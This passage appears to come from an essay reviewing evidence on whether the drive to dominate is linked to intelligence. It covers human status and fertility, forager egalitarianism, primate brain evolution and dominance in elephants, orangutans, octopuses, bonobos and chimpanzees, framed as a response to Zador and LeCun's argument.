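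Lidborg, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes*, combined 96 studies with 177,044 participants to examine physical traits rather than status. Of the six traits they examined, all of which tend to differ between men and women, only strength or muscularity consistently predicted both mating and reproduction. Testosterone, which Pinker emphasises in his account of human despots, predicted mating but did not consistently predict reproduction. This is little evidence either way on whether testosterone makes men want to dominate, because a hormone can affect motivation without leading to more children.

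### Women's status, and contests between the sexes

Because rank can benefit males more than females, women may compete with each other less intensely than men do, but they still have reasons to compete. Human fathers usually help raise their children, so women can gain by competing for a good partner. They can also gain by competing for food, medical care and help with children.

Alami, von Rueden and colleagues (2020), in *Mother's social status is associated with child health in a horticulturalist population*, studied 142 children in a Tsimane village. Six women and six men ranked photographs of their neighbours by influence in community debates, skill at managing projects, and how much respect they received. Doctors separately weighed and measured the children and diagnosed their illnesses over several years.

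Children of mothers with more political influence were heavier and taller for their age. When a mother's influence was one standard deviation higher, the odds that an examination found a common illness were about half as large. In this village, 53% of examinations found one, so halving the odds would lower that to about 35%. Alami and colleagues controlled for income, schooling, the parents' height and weight, and the number of relatives nearby. But they tested three measures of status against seven measures of health in a single village, and so many comparisons can produce some links by chance. They also measured health, which is only an indirect measure of survival.

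Among nonhuman primates, rank is less strongly linked to fertility in females than in males, according to Alami and colleagues. But high-ranking females often raise more of their infants because they get more food and suffer less aggression. Zeng and colleagues describe the effect of rank as positive in most female mammals and more variable in women. In modern societies where people have few children, women with higher income or wealth often have fewer children, while for men the association is absent or weakly positive.

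Women also seem to face a greater social penalty than men for open dominance. In a Canadian study that Zeng and colleagues review, strangers worked face to face in same-sex groups. Women tended to like dominant women less, while dominant men faced little or no penalty. From childhood on, girls rely more than boys on indirect aggression such as gossip and exclusion, which observers miss if they only count fights. Evolved differences in tolerance of physical risk and norms that punish assertive women could both contribute to this pattern. A lack of open fighting among women is therefore weak evidence that they do not care about rank.

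Males dominate females in only some primate species. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard and colleagues, 2025) compared contests between the sexes in more than a hundred species. Males won nearly all the contests in fewer than one in five populations, and females did so in a somewhat smaller share. In most populations, neither sex won so consistently. Females tended to have more power where the sexes were similar in size, where pairs were monogamous, or where the animals lived in trees and a female could more easily escape an unwanted male. Our primate ancestry therefore does not determine one pattern of dominance between the sexes, and our two closest relatives, bonobos and chimpanzees, have different patterns.

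### How foragers restrain would-be dominators

In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people in egalitarian bands do care about power and actively prevent anyone from ruling them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. In his view, people inherited both a tendency to dominate and a strong dislike of being dominated, and equality results when those who would otherwise be subordinates act together on that dislike.

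Zeng and colleagues describe how members of a band watch for early signs of domineering behaviour, such as giving orders or keeping too much when food is shared. They begin with criticism and ridicule. If these fail, they may shun the offender, and in extreme cases they kill him. They also remind skilled hunters not to think too highly of themselves, which pushes the hunters to be generous and modest.

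Physical strength gives a man little protection against weaker people who can use language to plan together and poisoned arrows to kill him from a distance. People can also leave. Foragers often marry outside their band and exchange gifts with people elsewhere, so someone who dislikes a bully may have relatives or friends to join. A man who drives others away loses their help with hunting and food.

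These practices could reflect either a weak drive for dominance or a strong one held in check. Vigilance takes effort and would make little sense if nobody ever tried to take over, so some people must have the drive or be likely to act as if they did. But two ambitious men in a band of thirty would be enough to make vigilance worthwhile. The severity of the sanctions is better evidence of how much harm a dominator could do than of how strongly the average person wants to become one.

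Children are another source of evidence because they have not yet learned all of a community's rules. Zeng and colleagues review dozens of studies in which children as young as two formed dominance hierarchies in their peer groups. Physical aggression peaks at age two or three and declines from four or five, while children come to care more about fairness. This fits the idea that norms restrain a tendency that appears early. But other changes over the same period, including better impulse control, could also explain the decline. Some early aggression may also have little to do with dominance, since a toddler who hits another child to get a toy may just want the toy.

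Von Rueden and Jaeggi point to foragers on the west coast of North America who lived in settled, densely populated groups and recognised chiefs. In western North America more generally, men were more likely to have several wives where people had made good fishing sites into private property. A desire for rank that foragers had all along could explain why they behaved differently under these conditions. But a person who wanted only to feed a family would also have had reason to seize a good fishing site, so people may instead have found a new means to goals they already had.

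Long restraint could also have changed the drive itself. If bands regularly killed or expelled their most aggressive men, selection would have favoured men who were less aggressive or better at hiding it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that people adapted to a world in which coercion had to be subtle. The forager evidence supports Boehm's view that equality takes effort, but it does not show whether the ambition that remains is as strong as that of an ape living without such restraint.

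### Wealth, sharing and inheritance

Status and wealth are closely connected in many societies, but foragers who frequently move camp cannot carry much. In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), the anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished immediate-return systems from delayed-return systems. In immediate-return systems, people eat most of what they get within a few days and do not depend on stores or other long-term investments. The Hadza of Tanzania were one of his main examples. In delayed-return systems, people hold valuable assets such as boats, herds, fields or stored food, and need rules about who controls them.

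Woodburn attributed Hadza equality to more than a lack of possessions. The Hadza expected people to share whatever they didn't need, and everyone had access to weapons and could move away. A man who stockpiled meat would have faced constant requests for it. As in the models of food hoarding, storing food benefits the storer only if he keeps enough of it. Even someone who very much wanted to build up a store would have no good way to do it under these conditions, so the absence of stores does not show how much people want them.

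Where people hold lasting assets, parents can pass them on. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, measured how closely children's wealth followed their parents' in 21 populations. They counted bodily strength and skill, social connections, and material goods such as land and livestock as wealth. The link between generations was about twice as strong among herders and farmers as among foragers and horticulturalists, at roughly 0.4 compared with 0.2. At 0.4, the children of a family with 10% more wealth than average will on average have about 4% more, and at 0.2 about 2% more. Inequality was also greater among the herders and farmers.

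This is largely because land and livestock matter more to herders and farmers, and because parents can pass them on more fully than a hunter's skill. People in such societies therefore have a reason to gather more than they need themselves. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that where children's prospects depend on inheritance, parents may also have fewer children so as to leave more to each. Wealth might then improve grandchildren's prospects without increasing the number of children, a benefit that a count of children would not show.

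Attachment to possessions may depend on experience too. Apicella and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, tested whether the Hadza value an object more once they own it, as people in market economies often do. The researchers gave each person one of two similar items at random, such as packets of biscuits or lighters, and offered to swap it for the other. People with no particular attachment to their item should have swapped about half the time. Hadza in isolated camps did, but those with more contact with markets and tourists kept their item much more often.

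This result counts against the idea that all people are born with a fixed attachment to whatever they own. It does not directly test a drive to accumulate, because a person can be happy to exchange one lighter for another and still want ten. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since living near a market was not randomly assigned. Still, if a bias this common in market societies can be absent in people with little experience of markets, it would be unwise to treat modern consumers' hoarding as direct evidence of human nature.

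Men can gain a reproductive advantage with almost no wealth. In *Polygyny without wealth*, Chaudhary, Salali and colleagues (2015) studied the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo Basin who do not accumulate goods. Ten of the 70 men in the study had at some point had two or more wives at once. Among 39 men with the necessary records, those who had been polygynous had about 1.3 more living children than other men of similar age.

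To find out what distinguished the polygynous men, the researchers measured height and grip strength, then asked each adult in a camp to choose privately who should receive three sticks of honey. They used the number of sticks a person received as a measure of popularity. Polygynous men were barely taller or stronger than the others, but they received more honey. In one camp the most popular man received 17 sticks, while the average for men was 4.5. He was his camp's appointed spokesman, and the most popular man in another camp held the same role there.

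Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that a popular man's wide food-sharing network helps his wives while he is staying in another camp. None of the polygynous men had two wives in the same camp, which counts against the idea that they were popular because they had more in-laws. Only five polygynous men took part in the honey game, and the study did not directly test whether popular men had more children. Spokesmen also tend to end up with a larger share of gifts from outsiders, so they have some material advantage even without wealth.

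The case for an inherited drive to accumulate goods is therefore weaker than the case for an inherited drive for status. Mobile foragers had few chances to build up goods, and the BaYaka results suggest that social support can provide some of the benefits that livestock provides elsewhere. A person who inherited a desire for status and allies, and grew up where cattle or money brought both, would have good reason to gather cattle or money even without a separate drive to accumulate.

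### From reproductive success to an inherited drive

In the University of Richmond's *Jepson School of Leadership Studies professor publishes article*, von Rueden says his results with Jaeggi support the view that natural selection shaped and maintained the pursuit of status over hundreds of thousands of years. They do, since the view would be hard to defend if high-status men had no more children than others. But inferring an inherited drive from a correlation of 0.19 takes several more steps.

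Almost all of these studies measured how much status men had, not how much they wanted it. A man may have influence because he is strong or has many brothers, yet care little about his position. Von Rueden told Estrada that some people are born with advantages of size, family or charm. If those advantages also help men find wives, status and number of children will be correlated even among men with no ambition.

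It is also uncertain whether high status causes men to have more children. Good health could bring a man both influence and children, and children and in-laws could raise his standing by giving him allies. Some of the studies allowed for age, which matters because older men have had more time to gain both status and children. But researchers cannot settle the question by experiment, because they cannot assign men to high or low status for a lifetime.

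Selection changes a population only if the differences it acts on are at least partly heritable. Under the breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, the change in a trait from one generation to the next equals the trait's heritability multiplied by the strength of selection on it. Suppose the desire for status correlates at 0.19 with number of children, and the standard deviation in number of children is half the average. The strength of selection is then 0.19 × 0.5, or 0.095 standard deviations. If 30% of the variation in the desire for status is heritable, the average desire for status should rise by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation.

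A rise of 0.03 standard deviations per generation would add up to one standard deviation in about 35 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Even a weak correlation would therefore be more than enough to produce a strong drive, if the drive itself caused the correlation. Change at that rate could not have continued for 200,000 years, so either ambition also had drawbacks that balanced its benefits, such as injury or the anger of the band, or much of the correlation comes from something other than ambition.

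People might also inherit a flexible rule rather than a fixed level of ambition. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that people may adjust their behaviour to their own strength or intelligence, trying harder when they have a good chance of winning. If everyone inherited the same rule, differences in ambition would reflect differences in circumstances, and comparing ambitious people with unambitious ones would not show how the rule originated.

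Finally, people could learn to want status because it brings them things they already value, such as safety, company and sex. Someone who learned to want status would behave much like someone born wanting it, and would have as many children. Many people in rich countries still pursue status, although it now brings men few extra children and women often none. An inherited drive that evolved under older conditions would explain this, but so would the rewards that status still brings.

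## Whether rivalry drove the evolution of primate brains

The field studies measured how rank affects people who are already intelligent. The developmental reading of "necessary" is that contests over rank made our ancestors intelligent, which Zador and LeCun come close to granting. Biologists have tested this idea mainly by comparing the brains of living primates, and more recently with mathematical models of how a human-sized brain could evolve.

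### What a social explanation might mean

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primates are cleverer than finding food requires. Apes solve hard problems in laboratories, yet wild gorillas live largely on plants that take little ingenuity to gather. Humphrey proposed that the hard problems come from other members of the group. Unlike a fruit tree, a rival responds to what an animal does, so the animal has to think ahead about replies, as a chess player does. If clever animals win these contests and leave more offspring, each generation faces cleverer opponents than the last, which in turn favors still greater intelligence.

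Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* gave the competitive side of this argument its name. On this view, primates evolved large brains because intelligence helps an animal manipulate others, avoid manipulation and form alliances against competitors. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) list this view separately from Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, from the 1990s, although the two are often treated as the same idea. In their account of the social brain hypothesis, primates live in groups largely for protection against predators. Large groups tend to break up because members compete for food and want to feed, rest and travel at different times. A large brain helps them hold the group together.

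These hypotheses involve different skills. A monkey that hides a fig from a stronger animal is outwitting a rival. Monkeys that agree on where to sleep are cooperating. A monkey that remembers who supports whom is tracking relationships, which could help it cooperate or compete. Only evidence that selection favored outwitting rivals would show directly that rivalry made primates clever.

Most researchers have measured social life by group size, which rises with all of these demands at once. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs of animals and a group of 50 contains 1,225, so members of the larger group have far more to remember, along with more rivals and potential partners. Sometimes smaller groups may even be more demanding. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses* describes earlier findings that birds foraging in pairs or bonded groups have larger brains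 than birds foraging in big flocks, perhaps because close bonds demand more of a bird than numerous ones.

Direct comparisons of behaviour do not separate the explanations either. Shultz and Dunbar recorded whether each of 129 primate species showed behaviours such as deception, coalitions, tool use and caring for others' young. Deception and coalitions tended to occur in the same species as tool use, innovation and learning from others, so the pattern does not show which ability selection favoured first.

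### Why the comparative studies disagree

DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared 144 primate species in 2017 and concluded that diet predicts brain size and sociality does not. In 2019 Todorov and colleagues concluded that sociality predicts the size of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and diet does not. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022), Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues list both studies among 17 earlier ones with conflicting results and report their own analysis of 128 species.

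Body size alone accounts for about 80% of the variation in primate brain size. Grabowski and colleagues found that diet, mating system and group size together explain 31% of what is left, or roughly 6% of the total. Leaf-eaters tended to have smaller brains for their size, and species with more complex mating systems tended to have larger ones. Group size had a slight negative effect. Doubling it would reduce brain size by 2.7% over the whole history of primates, though this effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives.

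The mating-system result is the best evidence here for a social influence, but it is weak evidence about rivalry. One of the largest increases accompanied a change from mostly solitary living to groups in which males and females each have several mates. Such groups bring more rivals, but also more companions and relationships to follow. The change also coincides with a single branching near the origin of monkeys and apes, so something else that changed around then might have been responsible. Harems should be a better test of rivalry, since a male with a harem has to keep rivals out. Among monkeys and apes that do not specialise in leaves, harems went with the fastest growth in brain size. When Grabowski and colleagues left diet out of the analysis, the result reversed, and moving from groups with several breeding males to harems slowed brain growth by 48%.

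Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Many correct for body size, because a larger body needs more brain tissue just to run it. If two monkeys both have 90 cubic centimetres of brain, but one weighs 5 kilograms and the other 10, the heavier monkey has a small brain for its size, though it may be just as clever. On the relationship Grabowski and colleagues estimate, doubling body weight should raise brain size by about 47%. Shultz and Dunbar reviewed 44 published analyses and found that the results depended heavily on which brain measure was used. The table gives the number of analyses that found a link with each measure. The neocortex ratio compares the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with the rest of the brain.

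| Brain measure | Social organisation | Cognition and behaviour | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute brain size | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 2 |
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Brain size relative to body | 7 of 15 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 7 for leaf-eating, 1 of 5 for home range |

Shultz and Dunbar conclude that absolute brain size and the neocortex reflect cognitive and social demands, while relative brain size reflects the energy an animal has available for its brain. The pattern fits this conclusion well, but some of the counts are very small. Shultz and Dunbar also warn that many analyses reuse the same brain data and that researchers may leave nonsignificant results unreported.

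Diet, too, can affect brain size in more than one way. Finding ripe fruit may take memory and planning, which would favour a better brain. Alternatively, leaf-eaters may have less energy for their brains because they need a large gut. Grabowski and colleagues find their results more consistent with brains shrinking in leaf-eaters than with brains growing in fruit-eaters. If so, a rich diet may mainly supply the energy for a large brain, which doesn't explain why selection would favour one. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* makes the same objection to the idea that help with childcare explains human brains, since mothers could have used the energy they saved to have more children. A link between diet and brain size therefore does not rule out a social explanation.

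Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared 83 primates with 85 carnivores and found that different factors predicted brain size in each group. Diet was the most consistent predictor in primates, with some support for sociality. In carnivores, the best predictor was home range size, and sociality did not help predict brain size. They point out that brains grew about as much in bears as in the dog family, although bears are mostly solitary. For the human lineage, by contrast, *Collective action and the collaborative brain* describes the evidence for ecological explanations as fairly weak and reports that skull capacity is more closely related to population density than to climate or parasites. Denser populations would have meant more rivals, but also more people to work with and learn from.

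### How assumptions about evolution change the answer

Related species are not independent pieces of evidence. If an ancestral monkey species began eating leaves and gave rise to twenty small-brained, leaf-eating species, those twenty reflect a single change of diet. Most researchers account for this with a model called Brownian motion, in which brain size changes at random along each branch of the family tree, so species that separated recently should have similar brain sizes.

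Grabowski and colleagues object that researchers usually apply this model as if adaptation were instantaneous. Suppose a leaf diet lowers the best brain size from 100 to 80 cubic centimetres, and a lineage takes 10 million years to get halfway there. A species whose ancestors switched to leaves 10 million years ago would now have a brain of 90 cubic centimetres, and one whose ancestors switched a million years ago would still have a brain of about 99. Researchers who assume instant adaptation would treat both brains as showing the full effect of the leaf diet, and so underestimate it.

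They replaced Brownian motion with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a model in which selection pulls brain size towards the best value for each way of life at a rate estimated from the data. The choice of model can change the result. Among lemurs and their relatives, diet has no apparent relationship with brain size under Brownian motion. Under the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, with brains covering half the distance to their best size in about 4.4 million years, a leaf diet lowers that best size by 28%.

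The newer model also has a problem, because the data may not be enough to estimate how fast brains adapt. For primates as a whole, the best estimate of the time needed to evolve halfway to the brain size favored by a new way of life was more than twice the 73 million years that the family tree covers. Grabowski and colleagues therefore report how much two lineages would differ if they had lived differently for all 73 million years. They project a threefold difference in brain size between solitary living and living in groups with several breeding males and females, but differences between living species need not match this projection.

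Even a perfect model of the family tree would not show whether large groups favour large brains, or whether large brains that evolved for some other reason allow animals to live in large groups.

### Testing lemurs' skill directly

Lemur species with larger groups do not have larger brains, so researchers can study how group size relates to cognition separately from brain size. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested ten animals from each of six species on a task close to what the Machiavellian hypothesis describes. Each lemur could take food from in front of either of two people. One person could see the food and would snatch it away, while the other could not see it because she had her back turned, was facing away in profile, or wore a band over her eyes.

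The lemurs chose the food the person could not see 67.5% of the time when her back was turned and 62.1% of the time when she was in profile. They did no better than chance in the test with the band. Ring-tailed lemurs, which typically live in groups of about 16, averaged 75% across all the tests, while mongoose lemurs, which live in groups of about three, averaged 55%. Across the six species, each additional group member was associated with a score about 1.65 percentage points higher. Group size did not predict performance on a separate test of impulse control, and brain size predicted neither skill.

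Species that live in larger groups thus seem to be better at taking food unnoticed, but not at everything, which gives some support to selection through rivalry. However, the experiment covered only six species, and without the ring-tailed lemurs the relationship held only when the person's back was turned. Noticing where others are looking could also help an animal follow its companions to food or spot a predator. The experiment does show that a social skill can differ between species without a matching difference in brain size, so studies of brain size could miss some effects of rivalry.

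### Models of the human brain's energy budget

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) asked what conditions would produce an adult woman's brain of about 1.3 kilograms in a body of about 50 kilograms, given the energy needed to grow and maintain brain tissue. In their model, each female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, which she uses to get more energy. Selection acts on how females divide their energy as they grow.

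González-Forero and Gardner modelled a female who faces four kinds of challenge in getting energy. They tried every mix of the four and looked for the one that produced a brain and body closest to those of real humans.

| Challenge | Example | Share in the best mix | Effect of more such challenges on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One individual against nature | Foraging alone | 60% | Larger |
| Two partners against nature | Foraging together | 30% | Smaller |
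| One individual against another | Outsmarting a peer | 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how skill pays off |
| One pair against another | Two peers outsmarting two others | 10% | Usually smaller |

The shares describe the challenges an individual faces, not how much each challenge contributed to the size of the human brain. Cooperation makes up 30% of the best mix, yet it makes brains smaller in the model, because an individual can rely on her partner's skill instead of developing her own.

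Rivalry fails to produce large brains for a different reason. Suppose two competitors with 10 units of skill each get half the food. If one raises her skill to 20, she gets two-thirds. Once the other does the same, they are back to half each, and both have a bigger brain to feed. The gain would last if she used the skill to open hard-shelled nuts, because the nuts would not become harder to open. In the model, such arms races leave so little energy for growth that brain size can rise and fall in cycles, or individuals can reproduce early instead of growing large brains.

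In the model, competition between individuals does enlarge the brain when extra skill keeps bringing large benefits, but it also shrinks the body, so the result does not look human. The model produced human proportions only when the challenges were mostly ecological and the rewards for learning diminished slowly. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have provided those rewards by giving young people a growing stock of knowledge to learn from.

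In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the anthropologist McElreath (2018) praised the method for making precise predictions that could turn out wrong. He also noted that the model leaves out how culture itself changes, that some of its results depend on details such as how skill translates into reproduction, and that its relevance to intelligence in other species is unclear. A more important limit for the question of rivalry is that all the individuals in the model are female and compete only for energy. This leaves out contests between males over mates, where the rewards of winning can be greatest. The model therefore counts against the idea that competition for food drove the evolution of human brains, but it does not test whether competition for mates did.

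*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended the model to follow brains over evolutionary time as well as over each individual's life. Under the human conditions, adult brain size evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. Selection directly favoured only fertility, which the model represents by the number of ovarian follicles ready to release an egg. Larger brains evolved indirectly because, under a demanding ecology, genes that led to larger brains also led to more of these follicles later in life.

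In the model, selection does not directly favour a larger brain, in the sense that a woman with a larger brain but the same number of follicles would have no more children. This follows from the assumptions that survival never varies and that fertility depends only on follicles. The brain is still useful because it provides skills that bring in energy. If cleverness also helped people survive or win mates, selection could favour it directly.

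In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) compared the model's predictions with fossils. The predicted path to modern humans fits fairly well. For *Homo habilis*, an early human species, predicted brain size swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling at a realistic value, a pattern they call unlikely. They also know of little evidence about how early humans divided their time between the different challenges. The 60%, 30% and 10% come from searching for the mix that best reproduces adult brain and body size, so the model shows only that human brains could have evolved with almost no rivalry between individuals, not that they did. A model with contests over mates might fit equally well.

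The evidence suggests that social life had some influence on primate brains, but little of it specifically supports a role for outwitting rivals. Zador and LeCun may therefore have conceded more about the role of dominance in our history than the evidence requires.

### From how intelligence arose to what it needs

Even if later research showed that Humphrey was right and rivalry was the main reason primates evolved large brains, that would explain how intelligence arose in one lineage but not what intelligence requires. A trait can exist without the conditions that first caused it to evolve. Feathers, for example, appeared on dinosaurs that could not fly, probably because they gave warmth or helped in display, and birds now use them to fly.

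The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so selection would probably shrink it over many generations in a population that gained nothing from large brains. But the benefit that maintains a trait can differ from the one that first favored it. Shultz and Dunbar argue that primates first evolved greater cognitive ability to manage life in groups and later used it for finding food and making tools. If they are right, the ability could remain useful enough to justify the energy it requires even where nobody competed for rank.

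The Machiavellian hypothesis also separates the drive to compete from intelligence. In this account, the drive comes first and makes intelligence useful, because animals must already be competing before selection can favour those that compete cleverly. Animals can compete fiercely with very small brains, as honeybee queens do.

A long history of rivalry may have tied primate reasoning to competition, so that it now works properly only when there is someone to beat. An origin in rivalry would make this more plausible but could not establish it, because it is a claim about how living brains work, not about why they evolved. The claim predicts that an ape alone with a nut and a stone should reason badly, or that people who care little about rank should be poor at solving problems.

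## Comparing intelligence with dominance across species and people

Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American that the drive to dominate is not part of intelligence. If it were, every intelligent species would have it, and more intelligent individuals would tend to have more of it. They point to female Asian elephants, which live without clear hierarchies, and to orangutans, which live mostly alone. They conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us".

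### Elephants in Sri Lanka, Kenya and India

In *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants*, De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2016) compared females in a Sri Lankan national park with African savannah elephants in Kenya. They recorded 75 dominance interactions in Sri Lanka during a study with 1,923 hours of close observation, and 264 in Kenya with 1,161 hours. The difference in frequency is probably larger than these counts suggest, because the Sri Lankan count included signs of submission, such as backing away, while the Kenyan count covered only aggression.

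The researchers looked for a hierarchy by checking whether wins within sets of three elephants formed a consistent order. The Kenyan elephants showed such an order more often than chance would produce, even when the researchers cut the data to 75 interactions, but the Sri Lankan elephants did not. Age still made some difference in Sri Lanka, where the older female won 75% of contests between age groups, compared with 89% in Kenya.

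De Silva and colleagues attribute the contrast to ecology. The Sri Lankan park gets about four times as much rain, and no predator there seriously threatens elephants, so a female who dislikes her company can safely feed elsewhere. Companions often split up and adult females are often alone, which fits poorly with Zador and LeCun's description of "tightly cooperative groups". The ecological explanation also suggests that the Sri Lankan elephants had little to gain from dominance, which doesn't mean they had no desire for it.

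A study in southern India supports this reading. Gautam and Vidya (2023, *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*) watched female Asian elephants on a grassland beside the Kabini reservoir, where grass was about three times as plentiful as in the nearby forest. They recorded 1,680 contests, including displacements and pushing. Clans (the largest stable social groups) clashed in 84 of 92 meetings. Within clans, each female took part in about 1.15 contests an hour while feeding, a rate similar to that of many primates. Yet researchers who had followed three clans for three years in a neighbouring forest saw only one clash between clans.

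Observers can see more on open grassland than in forest, which may account for part of the difference. Gautam and Vidya also counted contests without testing whether the contests formed a hierarchy, so Zador and LeCun's statement about hierarchies could still be true at Kabini. But these elephants regularly took food from others by force or threat. Elephants of the same species, and presumably the same intelligence, behaved very differently in two neighbouring habitats. Brown's principle, that animals defend a resource when they gain more than they lose by doing so, explains this difference better than any fixed level of ambition.

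In Mongabay's *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016), a researcher named Chelliah warns that two elephants that seem to ignore each other may be establishing dominance through chemical signals, subtle posture or sound too low for humans to hear. De Silva and colleagues doubt that a strong hidden hierarchy exists, because elephants from different social units seldom mix.

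Zador and LeCun contrast these females with males that "frequently fight for dominance". However, *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* reports only 0.09 aggressive events an hour among wild males, about one every eleven hours. A settled hierarchy also reduces fighting, so rare fights do not prove that males are indifferent to rank.

### Intelligence without groups, and hierarchies without much intelligence

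Orangutans seem to be a clearer case, because they are large-brained apes that usually travel alone or with dependent young, and the females rarely fight. But Marzec, Kunz and colleagues (2016), in *The dark side of the red ape*, describe a female Bornean orangutan that attacked another with a male's help, and the victim died of her injuries. One death is not enough to show how often females compete, but it does show that a mostly solitary life does not rule out violent competition. An animal that seldom meets others has few chances to dominate them, so a lack of contests is weak evidence about what it wants.

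Octopuses are a more distant comparison, since their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Most live alone, yet they can learn to open jars and find their way through mazes. Their intelligence probably did not evolve through a long history of struggling for rank in a group. But octopuses do fight when they meet. For *Signal Use by Octopuses in Agonistic Interactions*, Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and Lawrence (2016) filmed wild octopuses at a crowded site in Australia. Those that turned dark and stood tall tended to press a confrontation, while those that turned pale tended to retreat.

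Many animals with modest problem-solving abilities have strict hierarchies. The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described the pecking order of domestic hens in the 1920s, and de Silva and colleagues mention dominance hierarchies among *Diacamma* ants. Dominance does not depend on high intelligence, which is consistent with the contest models.

Elephants, orangutans and octopuses show that intelligence can exist without a strict hierarchy or much group life. But none of them is a clear example of an animal that never tries to get its way by force, so they don't clearly show that intelligence can exist without dominance.

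### Bonobos and chimpanzees

Bonobos and chimpanzees are each other's closest living relatives, so apart from dominance they differ in fewer ways than elephants and octopuses do. For decades, biologists contrasted violent, male-dominated chimpanzees with peaceful bonobos. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, selection against aggressive males made bonobos gentler, much as breeders have made foxes tamer. If the drive to dominate were part of intelligence, that selection should also have made bonobos less intelligent.

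Neither bonobos nor chimpanzees appear to be more intelligent overall. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, gave both species a wide range of problems. Bonobos did better at understanding what others perceive or intend, and chimpanzees did better with tools and physical causes. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* cautions that these results may reflect differences in attention and motivation more than differences in ability. For example, wild bonobos rarely use tools to get food, but some bonobos in the laboratory have used tools as well as chimpanzees or better.

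A drive to dominate can prevent animals from solving a problem. *The founder sociality hypothesis* describes experiments in which two apes had to cooperate to get food. Bonobos succeeded more often than chimpanzees, especially when one animal could take all the food. Dominant chimpanzees often tried to take it all, and their partners lost interest in helping. Pairs of chimpanzees that tolerated each other well performed more like bonobos.

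But recent research has undermined the assumption that bonobos are peaceful. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,243 aggressive acts in 13 bonobo and 9 chimpanzee groups in European zoos. It found no overall difference in aggression between the species, even when only physical attacks were counted. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Aggression also varied greatly between groups of the same species. Two bonobo groups and one chimpanzee group were the three most aggressive, and the three least aggressive were also two bonobo groups and one chimpanzee group.

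Zoo animals do not have to search for food or defend a territory, so they may behave differently from wild ones. The field studies that Bryon and colleagues review have conflicting results. In one, male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. In another, male chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda made more physical attacks than male bonobos at Wamba. Each study covered at most three groups of each species, and groups vary so much that the choice of groups could easily decide the result.

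Wild bonobos compete for power. Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, analysed 1,786 conflicts between males and females in six communities. Females won 61% of them, although males are larger. The figure ranged from 18% in one community and year to 100% in another. Females often attacked together, and 85% of these coalitions targeted males. Where females formed coalitions more often, they tended to win more of their conflicts with males. Neither the proportion of males in the community nor the number of females sexually receptive at the same time predicted how often females won.

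These coalitions can also do serious harm. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack at Kokolopori in August 2024, when two communities met at a fruiting vine. Four females and a male from one community attacked a mother from the other. A young female from the attackers' community was soon carrying the mother's 52-day-old infant, which died the next day. Nobody saw the coalition attack the infant, and an adult female carried it and seemed to try to nurse it. Gareta García and colleagues therefore regard the death as a by-product of the attack, unlike the deliberate killings known in chimpanzees.

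Bonobos, then, do have a drive for dominance, but they still count against a tight link between that drive and intelligence. Chimpanzees kill members of their own and other groups. Nobody has clearly observed bonobos doing this, yet they seem no less intelligent. The two species also differ in which sex is usually dominant but not, as far as is known, in which sex is more intelligent.

The bonobo evidence also complicates Zador and LeCun's suggestion about testosterone. Chimpanzees fit it fairly well. In *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi‐Free‐Ranging Chimpanzees*, males made threatening displays about 0.33 times an hour and females 0.015 times, and 21 females never displayed. Yet female bonobos often outrank males, even though male mammals generally have more testosterone. Female gorillas also have clear ranks. Smit and Robbins (2025), in *Female gorillas form highly stable dominance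 relationships*, used 24 years of records and found that only two of 92 pairs of females ever swapped places. Testosterone may influence how hard an animal competes, but it poorly predicts whether a species competes for rank.

### Giving many species the same tests

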